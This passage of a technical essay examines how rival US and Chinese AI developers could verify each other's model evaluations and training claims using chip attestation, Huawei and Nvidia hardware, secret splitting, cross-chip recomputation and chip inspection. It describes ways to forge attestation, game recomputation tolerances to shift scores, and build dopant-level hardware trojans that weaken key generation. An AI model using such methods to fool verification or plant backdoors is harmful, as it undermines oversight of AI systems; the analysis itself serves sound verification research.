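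### Access to the chips

US policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, promised in July to let sales resume, and announced in December that it would allow exports of the more powerful H200. In November 2026 it tightened the rules for shipments to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese firms had rented computing power. Analysts also doubted in December 2025 that the Chinese government would let companies buy the H200. Nvidia says that governments on both sides block smuggling.

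An agreement that lasts several years needs a steady supply of hardware. Once processors that resist interposers become available, a Chinese developer that cannot legally buy them would no longer be able to prove its claims, even if they were true.

Many Nvidia chips in China apparently arrived without a licence. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, which found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (3.2 billion dollars) tied to Nvidia processors, many of them restricted models. That total includes planned investments, so it overstates what companies have installed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, the business-intelligence firm WireScreen examined 3,800 procurement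 records and found about 500 cases in which Chinese military units had sought Nvidia hardware.

Owners of such chips have good reason to avoid any contact with an Nvidia service, and they have seen that careless exposure to the internet can reveal the chips. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava spotted 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which US rules bar from China, inside the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava found them without a backdoor, through an ordinary Nvidia monitoring tool that can be reachable from outside without a password. Lava could not tell where the GPUs physically were, and Nvidia called the amount of smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

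An agreement that relied on Nvidia's attestation would therefore cover licensed chips best and leave out those whose owners have the most to hide. The two governments could negotiate an amnesty that let Chinese developers register unlicensed GPUs for verification without penalty, but this seems unlikely given the mood in Congress.

### American doubts about Nvidia

US lawmakers also doubt Nvidia's loyalties. On 2 December 2026, two House committees questioned its general counsel, Tim Teter, in private. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in a committee statement (*Moolenaar*, 2026) that Teter had revealed a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Under the alleged agreement, Nvidia promised not to move certain critical technology to the United States in return for approval of its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking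 equipment.

This is one politician's account of testimony that the public has not seen. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party* reports that China's competition regulator approved the purchase in April 2020 under seven conditions, two of which were confidential. It is unclear whether Teter meant one of those two, which technology the promise covers and whether it still applies. Competition regulators often attach conditions to mergers, and nothing in the statement suggests that China got access to Nvidia's signing keys. Still, if the account is right, Nvidia gave a foreign government a commitment that US lawmakers did not know about, and a US Verifier may wonder whether there are others.

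Politicians from both parties also criticised how Nvidia polices its exports. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports that the Democrat Gregory Meeks said nobody had really been in charge of compliance, and that the Republican Brian Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip company. Nvidia could still protect its attestation keys well, because different people manage keys and shipments, using different systems.

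Nvidia responded by promising more cooperation with the US government. It is creating a team to test the national security risk of its products and customers, and a post for a vice-president of global intelligence and national security. These steps may reassure Congress, but they give Chinese developers another reason to see Nvidia as part of the US security system.

### Where reliance would be reasonable

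The best case is a Chinese Prover with licensed chips on an isolated network. It does not need to believe Nvidia's denials, because it controls every connection out of the building, and the US developer can verify the reports in the United States. Many Chinese organisations, including some with links to the military, already run their own models and data on Nvidia hardware, so attestation would add little to the risks they have accepted. The remaining danger is that a licence condition or a revoked certificate could stop the chips or invalidate their reports, which would be a serious setback but would not expose the weights.

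A Chinese Verifier has weaker protection, because a report forged with a copied key would pass even if the Verifier checked reports itself and accepted only those from the US developer's specific chips. Intel can derive its processors' certification keys, so this forgery would be possible even if no one stole a key or hid a circuit in the chip.

The vendor's commercial interest offers some protection, because Nvidia might lose much of its value if customers learned that it had forged a report. If the loss were a trillion dollars and the chance of exposure one in a thousand, the expected cost of forgery would be a billion dollars. That would deter a company from helping a US developer fake an ordinary test score. It might not deter a government that believed its military lead was at stake, since the vendor's shareholders would bear most of the loss.

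A Chinese developer could reasonably accept US attestation for claims that nobody powerful has much reason to falsify, such as a routine safety score or the version of a model behind a public service. For a more important score, the developer can ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which does not rely on the chip vendor. But if a US developer promises to limit the training of its most capable model, such a proof is impractical because proving the full training run would take far too much computation. The US government might also want to falsify evidence about that training, so a signature from a US-designed chip would give the Chinese developer little protection. It would need evidence from something outside US control, such as a Chinese-made chip.

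## Would Chinese chips, or chips from both countries together, solve the problem?

A Chinese developer that wants evidence from outside US control could ask its American rival to run the test on a Chinese chip. China has several systems that could sign the attestation report, though few of them protect large AI models yet.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei makes the Ascend series of AI accelerators, which do the same work as Nvidia's GPUs. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a protected mode for Ascend that, unlike Nvidia's, does not need a TEE on the server's processor. The accelerator itself decrypts the model and the data, and the server cannot read the memory it hands over to the accelerator while the task runs. A Verifier would therefore have to trust one vendor instead of two: Huawei, which burns the root key into the chip and signs the firmware.

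There is little evidence that this design is secure. The researchers, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, built a prototype on a single Ascend 910A and argued informally that it was secure, but they left out side channels, which leak information through things like timing. The 910A is also an old chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* describes the much newer 950 series and a successor due in late 2027.

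Huawei (2025) has since described a protected mode for its commercial Ascend chips that produces a signed report of the chip's identity and security status. Huawei says that four pieces of its firmware and management software have passed Common Criteria evaluations, in which an outside laboratory tests a product against written security requirements. These evaluations cover individual components, not the protected mode as a whole.

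The products are still small in scale. Kunpeng's *Change Description*, from Huawei's server-processor business, lists support for connecting one Ascend 310P card to a protected virtual machine. Kunpeng's *Feature Updates* describes a later release that can run AI models in protected containers, again on a single card. The largest models need many cards, and Huawei describes protecting whole clusters as a future goal.

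Huawei's Kunpeng processors use technology from the British company Arm. Arm has a TEE design for whole virtual machines, called CCA, but Huawei wrote in 2025 that Arm servers on the market lacked the full hardware for it. Huawei therefore imitated CCA using TrustZone, an older Arm feature that controls which software can access which memory. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so an interposer could read the data directly unless Huawei adds encryption separately. Documentation for the newer Kunpeng 950 describes support for CCA. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that CCA's attestation does not automatically extend to the memory of a separate GPU. The GPU needs its own report, and B has to check that the two reports belong together.

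Huawei's cloud has another system, QingTian Enclave, and Huawei says customers already use it in production, including to run AI models confidentially. Huawei runs a separate certificate authority for each QingTian deployment. A customer has to trust Huawei as both designer and operator, much as the evaluators in Google's 2026 pilot had to trust Google.

### Hygon, the national standards and Ant Group

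Hygon's server processors are based on AMD's first Zen design, which AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. Its encrypted virtual machines, called CSV, are modeled on AMD's SEV, but their certificates lead back to a Hygon root key. Researchers have published far less about attacking CSV than about attacking SEV, so B could infer little from a short list of known flaws. CSV protects ordinary virtual machines, but a large model would also need an accelerator with a protected mode.

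China also has its own security-module standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). Like the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in most PCs and servers, a TCM records hashes of the software that loads at start-up and signs the record. It uses China's national algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. Kunpeng's *What's New* lists functions based on the SM algorithms in Huawei's confidential-computing software.

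The algorithms are public, and nobody has published a practical attack on any of the three. A US developer can check an SM2 signature as easily as any other, but still has to trust the module's manufacturer with the key. A TCM also can't hide a running model from the server's owner, because it only measures and signs.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, worked with Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop a TEE that doesn't depend on one processor vendor. It needs only a TPM and the virtualisation features that most server processors have. *HyperEnclave* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor of about 7,500 lines of code that starts early, takes control of the machine and isolates protected programs from the operating system. The TPM signs the attestation report. The team built the system on AMD servers, where it slowed a database by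 5%, and deployed it at a financial-technology company for privacy-preserving computation.

*Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) calls HyperEnclave's cross-platform design a key advantage. The design lets a company change its supplier, but at any one time users still have to trust the processor, its lowest-level firmware and the TPM. The TPM's maker installs the root key and could help forge a report, while a flaw in the processor could expose the data. HyperEnclave therefore makes users less dependent on any particular company, but it doesn't reduce the number of companies they have to trust.

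The design also assumes that nobody physically attacks the machine while it starts, but A owns the machine and could do so. Jia and colleagues suggest that a trusted party could supervise each start using a separate security device, but this would bring back the human go-between. Ant Group has since presented HyperGPU, which DataFunSummit's *How HyperGPU Unlocks Secure GPU Power for Large AI Models* describes as a way to turn ordinary GPUs into TEEs for running large models.

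### The same worries in reverse

A US developer that puts its weights on a Huawei Ascend chip has to worry that the firmware will leak them. If it receives a report signed with a Huawei key, it has to worry that Huawei helped a Chinese developer forge the report. Chinese objections to Nvidia and Intel are the same.

Chinese law gives the worries some basis. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a 2021 rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. Chinese officials could therefore learn of a flaw in Ascend's firmware before any foreign Verifier did. None of this is evidence that Huawei has forged a report or planted a backdoor.

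If each developer attests only on its own country's chips, the US developer sends a report signed by Nvidia and Intel and receives one signed by Huawei. Each side then holds a signature from a company that its rival's government can pressure. If the developers swapped chips, each Verifier would get a signature from a company it trusts more, but each Prover would have to load its weights into the rival country's hardware. Using Huawei's Ascend chips could also breach US export rules, as the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025.

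### Requiring two signatures

A and B could require both. A would run the test once on a US machine and once on a Chinese machine, and B would accept the score only if both machines signed the same one. Suppose that each machine comes from a single vendor, and that each vendor is corrupt with probability 10%, independently of the other. The 10% is only for illustration. A forged result needs both vendors:

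0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

But both machines have to read the weights and the questions, so one corrupt vendor is enough for a leak:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19%.

Either vendor could also block the test by refusing to sign or by returning a wrong score, and A and B might not be able to tell which machine was wrong.

| Arrangement | Forged result | Leaked secrets | Blocked result |
|---|---|---|---|
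| One vendor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two vendors that both see the secrets | 1% | 19% | 19% |
| Two vendors with the secrets split between them | 1% | 1% | 19% |

The US machine would probably contain chips from two companies, for example an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Corrupting either one corrupts the machine, so its risk is 19%. With a Huawei machine beside it, the chance of a forgery is 0.19 × 0.1, or 1.9%, and the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

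The figures also depend on which developer is estimating them. Suppose A is American and B is Chinese. To forge A's score with the vendors' help, Huawei would have to join a US company in deceiving a Chinese developer. B might think there is a 1% chance that Huawei would cooperate and a 30% chance that the US vendors would, which puts the chance of forgery at 0.3%. For the integrity of the score, each developer needs to trust only one machine, and it can be the one from its own country.

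Confidentiality gets worse for both, because A's weights enter a Huawei chip and B's questions enter chips from US companies. A can protect its weights by keeping the Huawei machine on an isolated network, as a Chinese developer could with Nvidia's chips. B can't protect its questions this way when the machines are in A's building.

### Splitting the secrets

The last row of the table requires that neither machine ever holds a complete secret. To split the number 37, A can pick a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, and give it to the first machine. The second machine gets 75, because 62 + 75 = 137, and the last two digits of that sum are 37. Neither number alone gives any information about the 37.

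Adding two hidden numbers is easy, because each machine adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, then

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

The first machine can compute x₁y₁ and the second x₂y₂, but x₁y₂ and x₂y₁ each need a share from each machine. The machines have to exchange disguised versions of their shares to compute these terms, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token. Functions such as exponentials need more exchanges. The machines also have to attach secret check values to the shares, because otherwise one corrupt machine could change the result by altering its share.

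Sending these messages takes up much of the running time of multi-party computation. Two machines in the same room could use a fast cable, but even a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes two seconds to carry 100 gigabytes, and machines running a large language model this way would have to exchange far more than that to produce a long answer.

Splitting the secrets also protects them better from the vendors than from the owner. If A owns both machines and breaks into both, it can recombine the shares. A and B could keep one machine each, but that would be ordinary multi-party computation between two rivals, with the TEEs as only a second line of defence.

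Splitting only the keys adds much less overhead. Huawei plans a "distributed RoT" for its cloud, which would store private keys and measurements in several roots of trust so that a fault in some of them would not compromise the cluster. As described, it would run entirely inside Huawei's cloud, so it would protect against faulty components but not against dishonesty by Huawei. Two rival vendors could each hold part of a decryption key in the same way. This would protect stored weights, but a machine that runs the model on unsplit data would still have to decrypt them first.

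### Are the two vendors independent?

The 1% in the table depends on the vendors failing independently. Suppose each vendor still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but when one is corrupt, the other is also corrupt 40% of the time. The chance of a forgery rises to 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The chance of a leak falls slightly, to 16%, because the failures overlap more often.

Shared suppliers could cause this kind of overlap. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures Nvidia's and AMD's leading chips, and made Huawei's early Ascend chips until US rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Chip designers in both countries have relied on design software from the same few companies, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. South Korean firms have supplied fast memory for both countries' accelerators. A malicious memory chip could record anything the accelerator stores in it unencrypted.

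Licensed designs also link the two countries' chips. Dhar and colleagues describe Arm-type cores inside the Ascend chip, Kunpeng's protected mode follows Arm's specifications, and Nvidia sells Arm-based server processors. A mistake in a shared specification could appear in both countries' products, even if their engineers designed the circuits separately. Intel and Kunpeng have less in common than AMD and Hygon, which would be the weakest pair because Hygon started from AMD's design and may have inherited its flaws.

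A shared supplier would have to attack two different products without either customer noticing, which is much harder than attacking one. US export controls are also pushing Huawei towards Chinese foundries and memory, which probably makes the two countries' chips more independent of each other over time.

A single skilled attacker is a more likely cause of a double failure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) warns that confidential computing may not be robust enough for agreements between states, because a state with strong cyber capabilities might find flaws in it. When A owns both machines, it can attack both with the same engineers and laboratory. Intel and AMD both chose deterministic memory encryption, and one kind of interposer defeated both. If the Chinese machine had a similar weakness, a second signature would roughly double A's work and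 add little to B's protection.

### Running the same computation on both sides' chips

B could repeat the calculation on a chip it trusts and compare the results, instead of requiring the US machine to prove what it was running. A false attestation would then not matter, because B would rely on the second result. Baker and colleagues include partial re-execution among their methods for checking a developer's account of its computing.

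The second run takes about as much computation as the first, which is far less than a zero-knowledge proof requires. For training, A and B could repeat a random sample of steps. Rerunning 1,000 of 500,000 steps would add only 0.2% to the computation.

Unfortunately, an Nvidia chip and a Huawei chip rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even when neither has been tampered with. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The two companies' chips divide up long sums differently, and they may also calculate functions such as exponentials slightly differently.

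Most of these differences are too small to affect the answer. But when two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. If this happens at one token in 1,000, the chance that two machines correctly running the same model produce the same 1,000-token answer is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Comparing hashes of the answers would therefore produce many false accusations.

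B can avoid most of this by giving the second machine the answer that A's machine wrote and checking each token. The second machine calculates which token it would have chosen given A's text up to that point, so one disagreement does not affect the rest. This is also faster than writing a new answer, because the machine can process all the tokens together.

B then needs a rule for how much disagreement to accept. It should accept a different token only if that token's score was so close to the top score that rounding could explain the change. Allowing any 1% of tokens to differ would be too loose, because a single token can be the whole answer in a multiple-choice test. Even under the stricter rule, A could choose whichever answer it preferred when two were nearly tied. If 2% of the questions had such near-ties, A could shift the result by up to two percentage points.

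Several research groups have worked on such comparisons. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models at higher precision than needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded the rounding direction in borderline cases. A second machine followed this record and reproduced the training exactly, and this worked across three types of Nvidia GPU. The largest model they trained was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

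For inference, *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A checker recomputes those values and accepts small differences. In the paper's tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the number format without false alarms.

Comparing Nvidia and Ascend would be a harder test, because the chips and most of their software come from different companies. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem. A dishonest developer would look for changes that stay just inside the tolerance and still move the score, rather than produce random errors.

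Both chips could instead run the whole-number version of the model that proof systems need. Whole-number addition gives the same total in any order as long as the numbers fit in the format the chip uses, so an Nvidia chip and an Ascend chip should produce identical results, and B would not have to allow for small differences. As with proofs, B would need assurance that A had converted the model honestly. Somebody would also have to rewrite A's software for Ascend, and both sides would have to check that the two versions do the same calculation.

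Recomputation still requires the second chip to read A's weights and B's questions. If that chip is in B's building, B can try to extract the weights, and if it is in A's building, A can tamper with the check. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides physically secure. A and B would then rely on their own guards and inspectors to protect the secrets, and on chips from both countries to get the right score.

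## Can anyone check that a finished chip matches an open design?

A and B could use a security chip whose design both can read, instead of choosing between an American and a Chinese vendor. Engineers have published several such designs. However, B cannot check a piece of silicon against a published design as easily as it can check source code against a hash. The chip could report a hash of its own design, but a chip built to deceive B would report the expected hash.

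### Three open projects

OpenTitan is a design for a small security chip that stores keys, checks a machine's firmware as it starts and signs reports. Google announced the project in 2019, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, runs it with several companies. They publish the circuit description, the tests and much of the firmware. They cannot publish everything a factory needs, because the designs for the flash memory, some analogue circuits and the basic logic cells belong to the foundry (the company that makes the chip) or to other suppliers. Google said in early 2025 that the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton had begun making production chips, with Chromebooks as the first planned use.

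Caliptra is a block that chip companies can build into a larger chip, such as a server processor or a GPU. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, hosts the code. The block's circuit description and firmware are public, but the rest of the chip remains the manufacturer's secret. AMD planned to begin using Caliptra in its products in 2026. B cannot determine from a product plan what is inside A's server, so B would have to ask the vendor which chips contain the block and in which version.

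Keystone, which is mostly software, creates TEEs on processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and MIT, and is now a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, another Linux Foundation group. A small program with the highest privileges uses the processor's memory protection to keep other software out of each TEE. Anyone can read that program, but the processor's design may be as closed as Intel's. Few AI servers use RISC-V processors, so Keystone has mainly been a tool for researchers.

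### An open block in a closed chip

If A's GPU contains Caliptra, B's engineers can read how the block derives its signing key, how it hashes firmware and what it puts in a report. They could look for mistakes like the one that exposed the secret seed in AMD's Milan processors.

The block still depends on the closed chip around it for almost everything it reports. It hashes and signs the firmware that the GPU passes to it, so a rigged GPU could pass the approved version and run a different one. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust might be a decoy, so a Verifier would have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it. Closed circuits also protect the GPU memory that holds the model's weights. The vendor may still load the block's secrets and sign its firmware.

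An open block therefore lets B check the part of the chip that handles keys, which is small enough for a few experts to study thoroughly. Even for this part, B needs evidence that the factory built the published design.

### From the published design to the chip

The published design is code that describes what the circuit should do. Software turns it into a netlist, a list of logic cells and the connections between them. Each cell does one simple operation, such as inverting a signal. Other software then places the cells and draws the wires to produce a layout of the exact shapes on every layer of the chip.

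B could try to repeat these steps and compare the results, as it did with the test program. Baker and colleagues point out that the software does not always give the same result, and that processing a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small security chip would need far fewer, but B would still need the same commercial software and the foundry's cell library. B could more easily work out which circuit the finished layout contains and compare it with the netlist. Chip companies routinely do this before manufacturing to find their own mistakes.

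The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils that transfer each layer's pattern to the silicon. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) considers an attacker who changes the layout on its way to the foundry or on the foundry's computers. One employee with access to the files could do this without anyone else noticing. Somebody could also swap the genuine chip for an altered copy during packaging or shipping.

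Next, someone has to put keys into the chip. The chip also contains start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code helps measure the firmware, so a malicious version could report a false measurement of itself. Baker and colleagues suggest imaging the memory that holds it. For later firmware updates, B has to trust whoever holds the signing key, as it trusts vendors today.

### Trojans that leave the layout unchanged

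A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip's circuits that leaks data or weakens a security function. Inspectors usually look for one by comparing the shapes on the chip with the layout. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how an attacker could insert a trojan without changing any of those shapes.

Transistors work because the factory adds small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to different regions of the silicon. An inverter has one transistor that connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is 0, and another that connects it to ground when the input is 1. Becker and colleagues swapped the type of dopant in parts of an inverter, so that the first transistor always connected the output to the supply and the second could no longer connect it to ground. The inverter then always gave 1, but its wiring and the outlines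 of its transistors stayed the same.

They applied this method to the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a 128-bit counter c with a 128-bit key k to produce its output, and both c and k normally hold random values. The trojan fixes all of k and all but n bits of c. With n = 32, the output looks random and passes NIST's statistical tests, but an attacker who knows the fixed bits has only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities to try. An ordinary computer can try them all quickly.

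The generator also tests itself by processing a fixed input and comparing a checksum of the result with a stored value. The trojan changes the result, but an attacker can choose which values the trojan fixes its bits to so that the checksum still matches. This would be serious for B, because anyone who guessed the secret number behind one of Intel's attestation signatures could calculate the signing key.

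In a second example, the team changed only the power consumption of two cells in an encryption circuit. The circuit still gave correct results, but for certain inputs one type of cell used about 120 femtojoules of energy instead of about 68. Someone who knew about the change could work out the secret key by measuring the chip's power consumption. A trojan like this would suit A well, because A owns the machine and can attach any measuring equipment to it.

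These were design studies, and Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real hardware trojan. They thought the hardest part for an attacker would probably be reverse-engineering the design and learning how the manufacturer tests it. An open project publishes both, which helps the attacker as well as B.

Some electron-microscope methods can show dopants, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, getting good images of a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult. B could instead image only the random-number generator and the circuits that handle keys.

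### Comparing chips with their design files

The largest public test of ordinary microscope inspection used four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. For *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues split into two groups. One group made ten changes to the design files for each chip, adding four logic cells and replacing six. The other had to find the changes without knowing where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the first group changed the files because the chips had already been made. This creates the same mismatch as an altered chip and an unaltered file.

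The second group milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the logic cells were visible. It then took thousands of images with a scanning electron microscope and used software to compare each cell with the design.

| Feature size | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
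| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software needed another two to five hours per chip. False alarms are not a big problem, because a person can look at 360 images in a day. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms, so a cleaner laboratory would help. The three missed changes matter more, because an attacker needs only one change to go unnoticed. All three were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

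The images also show only the lowest layer of the chip, so the inspectors can see which cells are present but not how the wires above connect them. To check the wiring, they would have to remove and photograph the upper layers one at a time.

The area of interest on each of these chips was only one or two square millimetres, while Nvidia's H100 measures about 814. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need around three and a half years to image the cells of a single H100, which has much smaller features.

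### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues hoped better images would reveal the changes they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out whether those changes were missed because of the microscope or the cells.

The researchers averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then recorded the positions of its vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. For every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, they calculated the share of vias that matched. For example, if 12 of 16 vias matched, the score was 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three larger process sizes and 0.5 for 28 nanometres.

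Five pairs of cells had identical via patterns at 28 nanometres, one pair did at 40, one at 90 and none at 65. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. Sharper images of the vias could not distinguish the two cells in a pair, and exposing the lowest layer of wiring would hardly help where their contacts are in the same places.

The new method found all the changes in the original test, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed at 28 nanometres. But they had chosen the replacement cells at random, while a skilled attacker would choose cells that look like the originals.

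To show what such an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered a design for Ibex, the processor core that OpenTitan uses. They replaced two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version with others that fitted the existing wiring. The core's check on whether a program may perform a privileged operation then always passed, so any program could read secret keys. Nobody manufactured the altered core, and a tester would expose this simple version by trying a forbidden operation. A trojan that waited for a secret trigger would be harder to find by testing, but it would need many more altered cells.

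The designers can defend against this by avoiding both cells of each identical pair. For the 28-nanometre version of Ibex, this meant banning nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer look like any of the cells around it. A and B would have to agree on this rule before anyone drew the layout. The rule does not protect against altered dopants.

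Dorschel and colleagues expect the cells to become even harder to distinguish as features shrink further. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from only one cell library at each size.

### Inspection that spares the chip

These experiments destroyed every chip, so B could never use a chip it had checked this way. Infrared light is an alternative because it passes through silicon. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographs chips through their backs with a slightly modified digital camera. The chip can stay in the finished product, and the equipment is simple enough for B's inspectors to check every chip.

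The disadvantage is low resolution, because an ordinary lens cannot show details much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and Huang uses a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres. In the 28-nanometre chip above, 1.47 million cells shared less than one square millimetre, so the average cell was about 800 nanometres across and would appear as a blur at best. An infrared image could reveal a different chip or a large added circuit, but not two replaced cells.

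Huang therefore combines the images with self-tests. The images limit how much extra circuitry an attacker can hide, and the tests check the details that are too small to see. This would make many trojans harder to build, but it would probably not stop the one in Intel's random-number generator, which added no circuitry and passed the built-in test.

X-rays can show much finer details. In 2017, researchers at a Swiss synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, imaged part of an Intel processor in three dimensions at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. However, they first cut out a piece only about 10 micrometres wide, and one square millimetre would contain about 10,000 such pieces. X-ray imaging can in theory leave a whole chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that high resolution still required a synchrotron. Sending every chip to one would be impractical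 for B.

### Destroying a sample

If the only reliable inspection destroys the chip, B can choose some chips at random for destruction and use the rest. Suppose that a share p of the chips is altered and B destroys n of them. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors examine 300, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that they recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only 70%, the chance would fall to 88%. If the attacker used cells that look the same as the originals in the images, it would be zero.

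A single altered chip is much harder to catch. If one chip in 10,000 is altered and B destroys 300, the chance of finding it is 3%. To raise that chance to 95%, B would have to destroy 9,500 chips.

How many chips an attacker alters depends on where the attack happens. A mask for a small security chip may print 100 copies side by side. If the attacker changes all of them, every chip is affected, and B would need to examine only one. But an attacker could change just one copy, which would affect 1% of the chips, the figure used above. Someone who swaps chips during shipping can target a single server.

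Testing 300 AI chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost 9 million dollars for the chips alone, before any imaging. Small security chips are much cheaper, and imaging 300 of them at 36 hours each would take 10,800 hours, or 45 days with ten microscopes. A and B could accept that for a chip they planned to use for years. They would also have to guard the remaining chips from selection until installation, since otherwise A could swap one.

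To hide a large training run, A would need thousands of altered chips that gave false reports, and checking a sample would probably expose them. A single altered chip could be enough to cheat on a safety test that runs on one server, but B can reduce this risk by choosing the server at random just before the test. If one server in 10,000 had an altered chip, B would have only a 0.01% chance of choosing it.

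Random choice doesn't help against theft. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a single altered chip in a group of AI chips that exchange unencrypted data could give an outsider access to everything the group handles. When many servers hold the same weights, a thief needs to compromise only one.

### Old chips and new chips

Harack and colleagues conclude that even a government with large resources probably cannot check a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, and nobody has a method for proving that two chips are identical. The government could watch the factory instead, but the designers and foundries would have to reveal trade secrets that their governments consider important for national security. Simpler chips with much larger features can be imaged reliably, but they are slower.

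Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about checking samples of modern chips. They propose that inspectors first confirm that the shapes on the chip match the claimed layout, then that the layout matches the claimed circuit. The semiconductor industry already does similar work when it investigates faulty chips or suspected patent violations.

To save time, inspectors could grind down many copies of the chip, each to a different layer, and scan them all at once. They could also scan each layer with several electron beams. Machines that draw masks already use up to 260,000 beams, but the proposal doesn't mention a comparable inspection microscope. Inspectors could also inspect only the security block. Baker and colleagues admit that all this would be expensive and list matching a scan to a design as an unsolved research problem.

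Harack and colleagues disagree less with Baker and colleagues than it seems, because they ask whether the particular chip in A's server is sound, while Baker and colleagues ask about the whole batch. Faster scanning would allow larger samples, but it would not distinguish cells that look the same or find an altered chip outside the sample. Checking only the security block would not solve the decoy problem either, because that requires B to trace the block's connections into the rest of the GPU.

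The microscope tests suggest that checking a security chip against its design is realistic today if the chip's features are 40 nanometres or larger and its designers avoid cells that look alike. Checking may also be possible at 28 nanometres, but the evidence is weaker. Chips with features this large are slower, but that would hardly matter, since a root of trust only has to hash some firmware and sign a few reports. The United States and China both have foundries that can make such chips, so neither would depend on the other for them.

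An AI chip made this way would be far too slow to compete. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend either making advanced chips cooperatively or designing a verification system that works even if those chips can't be trusted. The second option leads to separate checking devices built from simple chips.

### Who would hold the keys?

Even a perfectly built chip is useless to B if somebody else has its signing key. If A and B made a chip together, they would need a procedure in which neither they nor the manufacturer learns the key. They would also have to prevent anyone from certifying a chip that doesn't exist.

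The chip could generate its own key, but a weakened random-number generator would make that key easy to guess. A safer method mixes numbers from several sources. The chip produces a random number r, A supplies a, B supplies b, and the chip computes its secret as

s = H(r, a, b),

where H is a hash function. Nobody can calculate s without knowing all three numbers. If the manufacturer can predict r and shares it with A, they still lack b. B is therefore protected as long as it chooses b at random, keeps it secret and deletes it afterwards.

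A and B could do this at a key ceremony, a meeting at which both watch every step:

1. B and A each choose chips at random for destruction and seal the rest until the inspectors have finished.
2. Their staff bring the sealed chips to a room without network connections and check the equipment together, including the cables that carry a and b.
3. Each chip receives its two numbers, computes its secret and outputs only the matching public key.
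4. The chip permanently disables the circuit for loading secrets.
5. A and B both sign a certificate with the chip's serial number and public key, and each keeps a full list.

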